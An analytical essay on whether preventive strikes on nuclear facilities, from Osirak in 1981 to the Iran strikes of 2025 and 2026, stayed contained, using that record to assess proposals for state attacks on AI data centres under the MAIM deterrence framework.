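# Retaliation after preventive strikes on nuclear facilities, and what it implies for strikes on AI compute

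## Preventive strikes and how to judge whether they stayed contained

A preventive strike is an attack meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability later, when no attack by that rival is imminent. Israel carried out the best-known preventive strikes on nuclear sites. Its aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor in Iraq in 1981 and the Al Kibar reactor in Syria in 2007, and neither Iraq nor Syria responded with force. In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran fired back at both countries.

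Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each lost a nuclear reactor to foreign bombers and, surprisingly given the reactors' value, neither retaliated. Some strategists think states may one day attack each other's AI data centres and that the damage could stop there. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes measures intended to confine such a conflict to the AI projects themselves. The two raids seem encouraging, but if Iraq and Syria held back for reasons specific to their circumstances at the time, the raids are a poor guide to what a great power would do after losing its data centres.

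### Prevention, pre-emption and escalation

Politicians often use "pre-emptive" for any attack that comes first. The Bush administration's 2002 National Security Strategy applied the word to threats that were still some way off. *Striking First* (2006), a study from the American policy institute RAND, keeps to the older and narrower usage, in which a state strikes pre-emptively because it believes the other side is about to attack. Its model case is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. A state strikes preventively when it would rather fight sooner than later, usually because it expects the military balance to move against it. *Striking First* calls the Osirak raid "a classic preventive attack".

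Under international law, a truly pre-emptive attack counts as self-defence, but a preventive one usually does not. Some legal scholars have proposed an exception for an attacker that is about to lose its chance to stop the threat, with Osirak as the example, though the proposal had not won wide acceptance when the RAND study appeared. The likelihood of retaliation should weigh much more heavily in a decision to strike preventively, because the strike may start a war that would never have happened, whereas a state that pre-empts was going to have a war anyway if it read its enemy correctly.

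Retaliation is force that the struck state, or an ally acting on its behalf, uses in response to the strike. A complaint to the United Nations does not count. Escalation is an increase in a conflict's intensity, range of targets or number of parties. The two often occur together, but either can happen without the other. A small retaliation can let both sides stop, and the original attacker can escalate without provocation by striking again.

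*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), another RAND study, considers a conflict to have escalated when the fighting crosses a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. That makes escalation partly a matter of perception. An air force that destroys a single building at night, with few deaths, may consider the raid limited. The government that owned the building sees an attack on its homeland, which the study lists among the most obvious thresholds. The study calls escalation inadvertent when one side takes a step that it does not regard as escalatory but the enemy does. An attacker planning such a raid should worry about this at least as much as about deliberate escalation, where the enemy raises the stakes to gain an advantage or send a warning.

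Some targets are also more likely to draw an attack than others. A facility is exposed if its location is known and available weapons can destroy it. The RAND researchers, writing about American satellites, warn that systems make tempting targets when they frighten an enemy, are within its reach and are hard to defend. That description also fits an unfinished reactor.

### Two routes to bomb material

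A nuclear weapon needs a core of fissile material, and states have two ways of making it. The first is to enrich natural uranium, less than 1% of which is uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily. *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, explains that engineers turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges. Each round removes some of the slightly heavier uranium-238, which raises the share of uranium-235 a little. Most power stations use fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235. Highly enriched uranium begins at 20%, and weapons typically use about 90%. The early rounds take most of the effort, so a state that can make power-station fuel is often only months from having enough material for a bomb.

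The second route makes plutonium. Inside a running reactor, uranium-238 in the fuel captures neutrons and turns, through a series of reactions, into plutonium-239. Operators must then separate the plutonium from the other, highly radioactive by-products in the spent fuel rods. According to Carnegie Endowment's *A Plutonium Primer* (2004), they do this by taking the rods to a reprocessing plant and dissolving them in nitric acid. Destroying the reactor blocks the whole route because without it there is no spent fuel to reprocess.

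A reactor is also hard to hide. Grape, Branger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Development of uranium and plutonium based nuclear weapons* that satellites can detect the reactor building, its cooling towers or its heat plume. Enrichment plants can be more compact and have fewer detectable emissions. They leave traces, chiefly purchases of vacuum parts and corrosion-resistant materials, but an attacker can't tell from purchase records where to strike. A state can also spread centrifuges over several sites, so that an attacker has to find and destroy all of them.

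Timing adds to the difference. BESA Center's *Israel’s Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* (2025), by the former Israeli military intelligence analyst Dany Shoham, compares the three targets. The Iraqi and Syrian reactors were nearly finished but held no nuclear fuel, so they had made no plutonium and bombing them would not scatter radioactive material, whereas a later attack might have. Iran already had centrifuges running at several fortified sites and a stock of enriched uranium, which, unlike a reactor, can be moved by truck before or after an attack.

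### Four questions for each case

A strike is contained if it leads to no wider fighting within a stated period. The period is part of the claim, and "the strike stayed contained" means little without it. Four questions bring out what the bare word can hide:

1. Did the struck state, or its allies, strike back within weeks?
2. Did they strike back later?
3. Did the state rebuild what it had lost, openly or in secret?
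4. Did a wider war follow, and how soon?

A government that has not retaliated after a month may lack the means, may be busy with another enemy, or may be waiting. Outsiders can rarely tell which. Five months after the June 2025 strikes, Shoham still thought it uncertain whether Iran had finished retaliating, given its capacity for cyberattacks. Delayed retaliation is also harder to recognise, since a bombing or hack two years later can have several motives and the attackers may not claim it.

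Rebuilding matters for containment because a hidden programme gives the attacker a reason to strike again, and the second target is usually harder to find and better protected. Iraq is the standard example, and accounts of it differ. Shoham credits the Osirak raid with setting back an Iraqi bomb by decades. *Striking First* notes that Iraq afterwards took very successful measures to make its weapons programmes less vulnerable to attack. Iraq never built a bomb, but it also lost a war and underwent years of international inspections in those decades, so the raid does not deserve all the credit.

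A longer window for counting wider wars includes wars with weaker links to the original strike. The United States and its allies went to war with Iraq in 1991, ten years after the Osirak raid, because Iraq had invaded Kuwait, so it would be wrong to call that war an escalation of the raid. But a window of a few weeks would miss almost any war that a government took time to prepare. Since no single cut-off avoids both problems, it makes sense to give the interval between the strike and the war, and to ask separately whether the same dispute between the same parties connects them.

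### June 2025 at six months and at nine

Israel attacked Iran at dawn on 13 June 2025, and Iran launched dozens of missiles at Israel that evening. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June, and Iran then hit the Al Udeid air base in Qatar, which American forces use. A ceasefire ended the fighting after twelve days. Iran's retaliation was undisputed, but people disagreed about whether the war had spread. For the rest of that year, a fair number of analysts thought it had not.

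*Silent frontlines*, an analysis by the Dutch institute Clingendael of why Iran's regional allies largely stayed out of the 12-day war, uses the heading "The war that didn't spread". Fathollah-Nejad (2025), in *The 12 Days of War That Didn’t Ignite the Middle East*, wrote in October that the fighting "remained narrowly contained". Analysts had predicted for decades that a war with Iran would spread across the region and send oil prices soaring, and he wrote that neither had happened. In December, Rezaeedaryakenari (2025), in *What Comes After the US-Israel Strikes on the Islamic Republic?*, found it still unclear how effective the strikes had been, because much of the nuclear programme was thought to be in underground or dispersed sites.

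Some analysts disagreed at the time. *The war on Iran*, from the Al Jazeera Centre for Studies, described the ceasefire as probably the end of a battle rather than of a war, because the Qatari mediators had stopped the fighting without resolving the underlying dispute. The EUISS, the European Union's security think tank, interpreted the attack on Al Udeid as a signal that continued war would harm Washington and its Arab partners, and reported widespread fear in the region that renewed strikes could draw the United States back in.

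The dissenters turned out to be right. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. This time they killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and struck its military as well as its nuclear infrastructure (Cook, Hoffman and Ewers, *The Iran War at Six Months*, 2026). Pakistan mediated a ceasefire and the two sides agreed a memorandum in June, but the war did not end. In early December ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) still reported stalled talks, exchanges of strikes and an American naval blockade.

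The second attack came eight and a half months after the first, so the June 2025 strikes count as contained if measured at six months but not at nine. An analyst who called them contained in December 2025 made no factual mistake but used too short a window.

The June 2025 strikes may have helped cause the larger war that followed, though the order of events does not prove it. The war was not delayed revenge by Iran, because the states that had struck it in June started the war. CFR's *The End of Nuclear Diplomacy* (2026) gives a better explanation, treating June 2025 as the real turning point. On this account, the strikes effectively ended the attempt to limit Iran's programme by negotiation, and Israeli policymakers came to speak of "mowing the grass", meaning recurring strikes that buy time without solving the problem. If so, the larger war grew out of what the June strikes had left undone.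 That cannot be the only cause, because the 2026 campaign also rested on hopes that the Iranian government would collapse. Still, the parties were the same and the nuclear programme was again among the targets, so the two rounds are much more closely connected than Osirak and 1991.

The later war also changed how people interpreted Iran's earlier restraint. *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (Chatham House, July 2026) recalls that some observers took the limited response of June 2025 for hesitation or weakness, but argues that Iran was keeping options in reserve while it studied American and Israeli missile defences. This is plausible, but it is a judgement made in hindsight. Iran was able to keep up attacks across the region in 2026, but that might also have been true if it had been short of options in June 2025 and spent the following months preparing. The episode does show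 that a state's mild first response is weak evidence of how it will fight if its attackers strike again.

### The claim about AI compute

AI compute means the chips used to train and run AI models, and the data centres that house and power those chips. In March 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, under which states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its AI projects. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being hit first. Their escalation ladder runs from spying through covert tampering with training runs, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres or their power plants to broader hostilities. They think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. They also want states to make the ladder clear to one another in advance and to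 build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would not endanger a population. In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja replied, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, to critics who had judged MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation. They wrote that MAIM means disabling a dangerous project before it succeeds, "analogous to the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". They add that the biggest data centres are too large and give off too much heat to go underground easily, which leaves them exposed in the same way as a reactor.

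It is generous to call an attack on an unfinished AI project "preemption". In the narrower usage, such an attack is preventive unless the project itself amounts to an imminent attack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly every task) could count as an act of war. They also write that escalation is unavoidable without cooperative measures. Their essay's comparison with Iran dates from 22 September 2025, exactly three months after the American bombing, when the ceasefire was still holding. The larger war began five months later.

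## Strikes that states made, considered and abandoned, 1941 to 2000

Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria were unusual, because most attacks on nuclear facilities happened during wars already under way. Several governments also planned peacetime strikes but dropped them. Those abandoned plans are relevant to whether strikes stay contained, because the strikes that governments decide against may be the most dangerous ones.

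### Counting attacks and abandoned plans

After Israel bombed the Syrian reactor in 2007, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps began collecting every case since 1941 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities, and every known case in which a state seriously considered an attack but did not carry it out. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), they used the cases up to 2000 to test what leads a state to attack, or seriously consider attacking, a country that does not yet have nuclear weapons. They counted the use of force as an attack only if a government had approved it and meant it to delay the target in getting a bomb.

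Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, a later survey of the same history, puts the number of attacks on such countries at more than a dozen. Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, work with 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007, or 15 without Al Kibar. The survey also describes seven pairs of states in which one considered striking the other and held back:

- Egypt against Israel in 1967
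- the United States against China in the early 1960s
- the Soviet Union against South Africa in the 1970s
- India against Pakistan in the 1980s
- Pakistan against India in 1984
- South Korea against North Korea in 1991
- the United States against North Korea in 1994

Fuhrmann and Kreps proposed that the decision whether to strike a rival's nuclear facilities depends mainly on how threatening the rival's bomb would be. They expected the threat to be greater when the two states had a history of violent conflict, the target had a highly autocratic government, or their foreign policy interests conflicted. Their results supported this. For violent conflict, they estimated a coefficient of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. The estimate is almost three times its standard error, so a link this strong would rarely appear by chance. The size of the effect is much less certain, since the 95% confidence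 interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8.

Fox and colleagues reran the original data and code for *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* in 2020 and got the same figures, according to FORRT's entry on the paper in an online atlas of replication attempts. The rerun did not test whether different choices about what to count would change the figures, and researchers could easily disagree about those choices, such as when talk of a strike becomes serious consideration. The dataset also probably misses some cases, because researchers can find abandoned plans only where archives or former officials have disclosed them, and American archives are much more open than Soviet or Chinese ones.

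### Attacks during existing wars

British commandos made the first attempt in 1942, against a plant in German-occupied Norway that produced heavy water for Germany's reactor research, but the raid failed. Allied bombers set production back by a few months in November 1943, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water in 1944. American aircraft bombed many Iraqi nuclear sites during the Gulf War in 1991.

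Iraq's attacks on the Bushehr nuclear power plant in Iran belong to the same group. Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, and within days Iranian jets returning from another raid lightly damaged Osirak. Iraq first raided Bushehr, which Iran was building with West German help, on 24 March 1984. It attacked the plant several more times, despite an IAEA resolution against strikes on nuclear installations, and in 1987 it killed a West German nuclear official there. According to Fuhrmann, Iraq was bombing economic and industrial targets in general. If so, these raids probably do not meet the definition that he and Kreps adopted, which requires an intention to delay the development of a nuclear bomb.

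The Bushehr raids also provide little evidence about retaliation. Iran and Iraq were already in the fourth year of a war, so the raids could not have started one. Iran also had plenty of other reasons to bomb Iraq, and nobody can say which of its attacks were a response to Bushehr.

Evidence about containment therefore has to come from peacetime strikes, and up to 2007 there were only a handful, all on Iraq or Syria. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012) counts only Israel's raids on the two countries. The number depends partly on when one thinks the Gulf War ended. The US Navy fired cruise missiles at an Iraqi enrichment plant in January 1993, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq again in December 1998. *The Reputation for Restraint* (Bélanger 2018) classes the 1998 bombing as a peacetime strike.

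The wartime attacks were also less effective at delaying weapons programmes. Kreps and Fuhrmann found that attackers often missed, either because the operation went wrong or because they did not know where the important sites were. Some Iraqi facilities survived the Gulf War because the United States was unaware of them. Peacetime attacks caused modest delays. The attacks that worked came long before the threat was imminent, which is also when an attacker has the weakest case under international law. Any estimate of the delay depends on what Iraq and Syria would have done if Israel had not attacked their reactors, and two cases provide little evidence.

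### The United States and China, 1963 and 1964

China began its nuclear weapons programme in 1955, and by early 1963 President Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would be intolerable. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to trace how his administration, and then Lyndon Johnson's, considered stopping the programme.

Kennedy was attracted to the idea of an untraceable attack. William Foster, who ran the American arms control agency, remembered him wondering aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could take out the Chinese facilities. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) reproduces a diary entry that records talk of an "accidental drop" at a White House meeting on 21 June 1963. The State Department left that passage out of its published history.

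Fear of retaliation appears early in the documents. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, answered a question about how to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests. Their acting chairman, General Curtis LeMay, called open military force unrealistic. He warned that China might sign a ban under pressure and then break it, and that retaliation and escalation were strong prospects if the United States acted alone. The Chiefs thought Soviet cooperation might make "the difference between escalation and quick acquiescence".

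American officials therefore kept asking Moscow for help. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, refused to discuss the matter in May 1963, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest when Kennedy's envoy raised it in July. Planning continued, and in September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly that far without being shot down. By December the Joint Chiefs had a plan for a conventional air attack, but it needed so many sorties that they suggested also considering a nuclear attack.

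Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, wrote the fullest assessment in April 1964. He warned that the United States might not know about all the targets, and that destroying the known ones would delay China's program by perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground. He could not rule out retaliation against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia, and he expected an unprovoked attack to harm the United States diplomatically. He had already concluded that a nuclear-armed China would remain cautious and that its bomb would not change the military balance in Asia, so he did not think the threat justified these risks.

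He had good reason to doubt the targets. American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium and believed that a plant at Baotou contained the reactor to make it. China instead used highly enriched uranium, which its plant at Lanzhou had been producing since January 1964. Robert Johnson had thought the Lanzhou plant might never be finished. A raid on Baotou alone would have risked retaliation without stopping the bomb.

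By September a test looked close. Robert Johnson again stressed that striking first would do lasting political damage, in a memorandum summarised in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001). On 15 September the president's senior advisers agreed to let the test happen rather than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They left open an attack if the United States and China were already fighting, or a joint operation with the Soviet Union. The president approved this position. Ten days later Dobrynin turned down another approach, which in Burr and Richelson's view effectively settled the argument. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

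Fear of retaliation probably did not decide the matter alone. The president was weeks from an election in which he was running as the candidate of peace, and he wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam. His concern about Vietnam was also a fear of escalation, but a broader one than the fear that China would retaliate for a particular raid. He also had less reason to accept any risk because the State Department thought the United States could live with a Chinese bomb.

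### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

In 1969 China had a small nuclear force and was fighting a series of border clashes with the Soviet Union. Moscow made threats. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, when these did not work Moscow began asking foreign governments how they would react to a nuclear first strike on China. Chinese leaders learned of this and took the threat seriously.

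By mid-October Mao Zedong and the rest of the central leadership had fled Beijing. According to CNA (2010), an American defence research organisation, China put its nuclear forces on full alert on 18 October, the only time it had ever done so. Chinese leaders feared that Moscow would use the border talks as cover for a surprise attack, though CNA judges that they had little reliable evidence for this. The talks resumed that month and the crisis ended without a strike.

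It is hard to establish how much the prospect of Chinese retaliation worried Moscow. The declassified documents on the crisis collected by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, come from the American government, so they are useful evidence of how American officials saw the risks but only indirect evidence of how Soviet leaders reasoned. According to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* from the time, there was "some chance" that Moscow might think it could hit China's nuclear and missile sites without getting into a prolonged, large-scale war. The American analysts also assumed that the military and political uncertainties weighed heavily on Soviet leaders.

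Soviet leaders may also have made the threats mainly to bring China to the negotiating table. If so, they succeeded, and they may never have had a firm plan to attack. Either way, the threats led China to put nuclear weapons on alert, although the Soviet Union never attacked.

### The United States and North Korea, 1994

The crisis in Korea began when IAEA inspectors found irregularities at North Korean nuclear plants and the agency sought authority for special inspections. North Korea responded by announcing that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons. The United States considered bombing the plants. William Perry, then defence secretary, later wrote that he and his colleagues considered the programme dangerous and "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". The two sides eventually negotiated the Agreed Framework, under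 which North Korea stayed in the treaty and the United States and its allies agreed to supply reactors for generating electricity.

Perry's statement suggests that officials thought a strike might start a war but had not ruled it out for that reason. Fuhrmann thinks the likely military consequences were part of the reason the United States held back. Both could be true, though Perry published the remark in 2002, eight years afterwards, and a former defence secretary has some incentive to remember himself as resolute. Because of the bargain, the United States never had to make a final choice between accepting the programme and risking a war, so we can't tell from this case whether fear of retaliation would have prevented a strike.

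### The selection effect

In each of these cases, people in or close to the decision saw a serious chance that a strike would start a wider conflict, and no strike followed. If governments generally behave like this, the strikes that take place will look safer than strikes in general. An invented example shows roughly how large this selection effect can be.

Suppose that states have 20 possible strikes, ten with a 10% chance of major retaliation and ten with a 60% chance. If they carried out all 20, they should expect major retaliation after seven (one from the first ten and six from the second), or 35%. If they carried out only the ten safer ones, a historian would expect to find major retaliation after one in ten, which is the correct rate for those strikes. An official who applied that 10% to one of the untried strikes would understate its risk by a factor of six.

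The record is also short, which makes the risk of retaliation hard to estimate. If two independent strikes each carry a 10% risk of retaliation, there is an 81% chance that neither is answered. That chance is 42% if each strike carries a 35% risk, and 16% if each carries a 60% risk. The lack of retaliation after Israel's raids in 1981 and 2007 is some evidence that those raids were low-risk, but it is also fairly compatible with a risk that most governments would find alarming. It is even weaker evidence about strikes on other kinds of target.

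There is some reason to think attackers pick easier targets. Iraq and Syria each relied on one main facility when Israel struck, so a single raid could be enough. *Unfair fights*, a study that builds on bargaining models of war, concludes that preventive conflict is more likely when one side starts out much stronger than the other. A much weaker state will usually have less to retaliate with.

India's plans against Pakistan are a less clear example of the selection effect. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on the enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute, partly because it feared international condemnation. Fuhrmann thinks war was a possible, and perhaps likely, result of such a raid, so the record of strikes carried out does omit a dangerous one. The selection effect does not require attackers to be thinking about retaliation, as long as whatever stops them tends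 to stop the riskier strikes.

Governments can also switch to quieter methods. Horschig's *Replication Data for: Turning a Blind Eye* describes a newer dataset of preventive attacks on nuclear programmes from 1942 to 2023. The dataset's most common method is assassination, followed by airstrikes, sabotage and cyberattacks. A state that expects retaliation for an airstrike may decide to kill a scientist instead, and a list of bombed facilities would not show that choice.

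### Does fear of retaliation deter attackers?

In Fuhrmann and Kreps's data, the prospect of military retaliation did not deter states from attacking, although it would have if selection worked as neatly as in the example. Concern about international condemnation did not appear to deter them either. The perceived threat mattered more, and Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that states will accept serious consequences when they believe a rival's bomb would greatly endanger them. The record should therefore include some high-risk strikes.

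Bélanger also emphasizes threat in explaining American decisions. He argues that officials who oppose a strike cite the target's past restraint, and that a strike becomes much less likely if they persuade their colleagues. Robert Johnson made a similar argument in 1963, when he said that China would stay cautious. On this view, the United States did not strike China largely because a Chinese bomb came to look tolerable.

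This is a real problem for the simple selection story, but selection could still matter a good deal. The dataset includes abandoned plans as well as attacks. To the extent that the tests treat the two alike, a government that planned a strike and dropped it for fear of retaliation counts the same as one that went ahead. Such tests can identify the programmes that make rivals consider force, but they are much less informative about whether a plan becomes an attack, which is where fear of retaliation would probably have most of its effect. Fuhrmann's later survey supports this reading. It lists military costs among the reasons the United States did not bomb China or North Korea, while noting that many such factors were insignificant in the statistical analysis.

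With so few cases, it is also difficult to separate the effects of fearing a rival's bomb and fearing its retaliation. The rival whose bomb a government fears most can often hit back hard. If fear of the bomb pushes the government towards attacking and fear of retaliation holds it back, the two effects may partly cancel out in the data, and the danger of retaliation will seem to have no effect.

In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps judged an attack on Iran less likely than press coverage implied, partly because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with it. Both countries attacked Iran in 2025, but Israel and Iran had exchanged direct fire by then, so a theory that emphasizes past conflict would have given a higher probability than in 2012.

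The finding about retaliation does not extend to nuclear-armed targets. Fuhrmann and Kreps studied when states attack countries without nuclear weapons, so none of their targets could have retaliated with one. The evidence about nuclear-armed states up to 2000 is thinner and suggests more caution. Some prominent Americans called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union considered striking China in 1969, but neither attack took place. Iraq did fire Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, during the Gulf War, but they landed nowhere near it. Sobek, Foster and Robison compared nuclear weapons programmes and military conflicts across many countries, and found that the risk of attack rises as a state gets closer to the bomb and drops sharply once it has one.

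Nuclear weapons do not fully protect a state, as conventional attacks on nuclear-armed states since 2024 have shown. But the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both have them, so a strike by either on the other's data centres would fall outside the cases in which Fuhrmann and Kreps found that retaliation did not deter strikes.

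## Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor

In the mid-1970s Iraq tried to buy a gas-graphite reactor from France. Reactors of that type make plutonium efficiently, and this one could have made enough for five to eight warheads a year, according to *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005). France sold Iraq two research reactors instead. The larger, which Iraq called Tammuz, became known as Osirak because it was modelled on a French reactor called Osiris. It was a poor source of plutonium because the ordinary water around its core absorbed neutrons that could otherwise have turned uranium-238 into plutonium. Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, nevertheless described the purchase in September 1975 as the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon.

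The reactors stood at the Tuwaitha research centre, about 25 km from Baghdad, and were nearly finished by June 1981. The United Nations expert report *Armed Israeli aggression against the Iraqi nuclear installations and its grave consequences* (1983) gives the larger reactor's power as 40 megawatts, although many accounts give 70, which was the power of the French original. France had delivered about 12 kg of weapons-grade uranium, enriched to 93%, but this was probably too little for a bomb of the kind Iraq could have built.

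### Two air raids in nine months

Israel tried sabotage first. Reiter reports that Israeli agents damaged the reactor cores with explosives at a French factory in April 1979, and may also have murdered three engineers who worked for Iraq's programme.

Iran bombed Osirak first, on 30 September 1980, eight days after Iraq's full invasion of Iran. Two Iranian F-4 jets hit the site without destroying it. Iraq then kept IAEA inspectors out for several months, saying that the building was unsafe. Iraqi leaders also suspected Israel of attacking the reactor. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Saddam Hussein and Senior Iraqi Officials Discussing the Conflict with Iran* (1980) summarises a meeting that October at which they discussed several attacks on it by Israeli fighters. They were apparently wrong, but by the 1981 raid they may have believed that they had already let one Israeli attack go unanswered.

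Israel attacked the reactor on 7 June 1981 with eight F-16s carrying bombs and six F-15s escorting them. The aircraft crossed Jordanian, Saudi and Iraqi airspace. The target was roughly 900 km from Tel Aviv in a straight line, and somewhat further by the route they took. The bombing lasted less than two minutes, and all the aircraft returned.

At least three bombs hit the reactor building. One made a hole in the containment structure, and another went through it and exploded inside, wrecking the control room. Part of the structure fell into the reactor tank, water flooded the building and the foundations cracked. The UN experts estimated the loss at several hundred million dollars and thought rebuilding would take at least five years. Iraq told them that three people had died, including a French technician and someone killed by a bomb that went off during the clean-up. The Independent's *Israel's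 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) gives a toll of at least ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Either toll is low for an attack on the outskirts of a capital, and the low toll probably made it easier for Iraq not to respond.

The raid could have killed many more people if it had happened a year later. Neither reactor contained fuel, and the used fuel in a nearby pool survived intact. The experts thought that radiation might have killed people within several kilometres if Israel had bombed a running reactor. Under pessimistic assumptions, with the wind blowing towards Baghdad, they could not rule out 200 to a few thousand later deaths, mostly from cancer. Israel gave this danger as a reason for attacking when it did.

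Israel announced the raid and defended it. In a 1981 speech, Prime Minister Menachem Begin said Israel would not let any enemy develop weapons of mass destruction (LBC/IRN, *Menachem Begin defends bombing of Iraqi nuclear plant*, 1981). Under this policy, which became known as the Begin doctrine, Iraq could expect another raid if it rebuilt the reactor. By announcing the raid, Israel also gave up the deniability that later helped keep the situation calm after its 2007 raid in Syria.

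### Why Iraq did not strike back

After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American forces captured recordings of Saddam's private meetings. *A Survey of Saddam's Audio Files 1978–2001* (Woods, Palkki and colleagues, 2010) contains translated extracts. In those from June and late 1981, Saddam talks at length about the raid but does not discuss whether to attack Israel in return. Any account of why he did not retaliate is therefore an inference from what he said about other things and from what Iraq was able to do.

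The war with Iran is the most obvious explanation for why Iraq did not retaliate. Iraq had been fighting for almost nine months when Israel struck, and by October the invasion had stalled. In a recording probably made that year, Saddam complained that Iraq could not buy weapons on the black market as easily as Iran could. He also thought Israel wanted the war to continue, and told his advisers in late 1981 that Israeli planners hoped to keep Iraq "preoccupied with Iran". He said Israel had bombed the reactor partly because an Iraq with a nuclear deterrent could have stopped worrying about Iran. Saddam therefore had good reason not to open a second front, though he never gives this as his reason in the published extracts.

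Iraq could not attack Israel by land because its troops would have had to cross Jordan or Syria, and Syria was supporting Iran. When Saddam described a future war against Israel to senior officials in March 1979, he assumed that Syria and perhaps Jordan would fight alongside Iraq, and even with their help he did not expect the war within five years. But the lack of a common border does not explain why Iraq did not attack from the air, as Israel had just done.

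Iraq did not retaliate, largely because it had few weapons that could reach Israel. Its Soviet-made Scud-B missiles had a range of about 300 km, and Tel Aviv is about 400 km from the nearest part of Iraq. Iraq had a few Tu-22 bombers that could fly far enough, but they would have had to get past one of the world's best air forces, and Iraq was also using them against Iran. It could perhaps have mounted a token raid, at the risk of losing the bombers and being humiliated a second time.

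Iraq later planned how to respond to another Israeli attack like the one in 1981. In 1998 a Jordanian newspaper published a memoir by Lieutenant General Hazim al-Ayyubi, who commanded Iraq's missile forces in the Gulf War. A passage released by the CIA describes a committee under the defence minister, Adnan Khayrallah, that drew up the plan. Iraqi aircraft would strike back first, followed by missiles aimed at military and industrial targets in Israel. Khayrallah died in May 1989, so the plan dates from before the crisis over Kuwait. By then Iraq had modified its Scuds to fly about twice as far. The plan suggests that Iraq's leaders had not accepted a rule against retaliating for such raids, and that they intended to retaliate once they had the means.

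Saddam also had reason to fear what Israel would do next. Before the raid, he already thought Israel's nuclear weapons would prevent the Arab states from using their larger armies. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* (2011) quotes him telling officers in 1978 that if the Arabs began to deploy, Israel would threaten them with an atomic bomb. In late 1981 he told his ministers that a nuclear attack on Baghdad was a strong possibility. They reported that they had finished 35 large shelters, each for 1,500 people, and that 25,000 people had borrowed money to build shelters at home. However, he feared Israel in general and did not link that fear to a decision about retaliation.

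Iraq also gained sympathy as the victim. More than 50 speakers addressed the UN Security Council, which unanimously adopted Resolution 487 on 19 June 1981. The Council condemned the raid, declared Iraq entitled to redress and called on Israel to open its nuclear sites to the IAEA. The United States voted for the resolution and suspended deliveries of F-16s to Israel, but quietly lifted the suspension within three months. The IAEA's member states voted to suspend the agency's technical assistance to Israel. An Iraqi counter-attack would have put much of this support at risk.

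Saddam cared about foreign opinion. In mid-June he complained that the international media had paid too little attention to Begin's remarks, and he said Iraq had a duty to keep explaining what the attack revealed about Israel. But foreign support brought Iraq little practical benefit. Resolution 487 imposed no sanctions, and an Iraqi official was still demanding compensation in 2016, according to The Times of Israel. Iraq seems to have used its restraint to seek diplomatic support, but that support was probably not the main reason it held back.

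Iraq therefore held back mostly because it had little ability to retaliate and was already at war with Iran. Fear of Israel's response made retaliation an even worse option. These causes are difficult to separate further because they all applied at once. None of them depended on Saddam seeing the raid as limited or tolerable, and he does not seem to have seen it that way.

### The secret programme

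Iraq responded mainly by changing how it sought a bomb: it would now try to build one in secret. Saddam had imprisoned Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, in 1979 on suspicion of helping the opposition. In September 1981 he brought Jafar back and, according to Reiter, told him that Iraq could not hold off Israel "without something to deter them with".

Jafar persuaded him to stay in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Leaving would have looked like an admission. By staying, Iraq could let inspectors confirm that Osirak was in ruins, and it could learn how to deceive them. The KGB taught Iraqi officials to disperse and disguise factories and to hide their heat from satellites. It also taught them to design buildings whose walls would blow out in an explosion, leaving the frame standing for quick repair.

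France declined to rebuild Osirak even though Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay. In 1985 Iraq began designing its own plutonium reactor, but it gave up in about 1988, having produced little more than theoretical studies. Iraq put most of its effort into enriching uranium. Its scientists worked on electromagnetic separation, in which magnets bend the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply than that of uranium-238, and later developed centrifuges with technology from West Germany. By August 1990 they had one working centrifuge and plans for a secret plant with 1,000. Jafar thought at the time that the centrifuges would be ready in 1993 or 1994. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, later estimated that the two methods together could have supplied enough uranium for two bombs by 1995.

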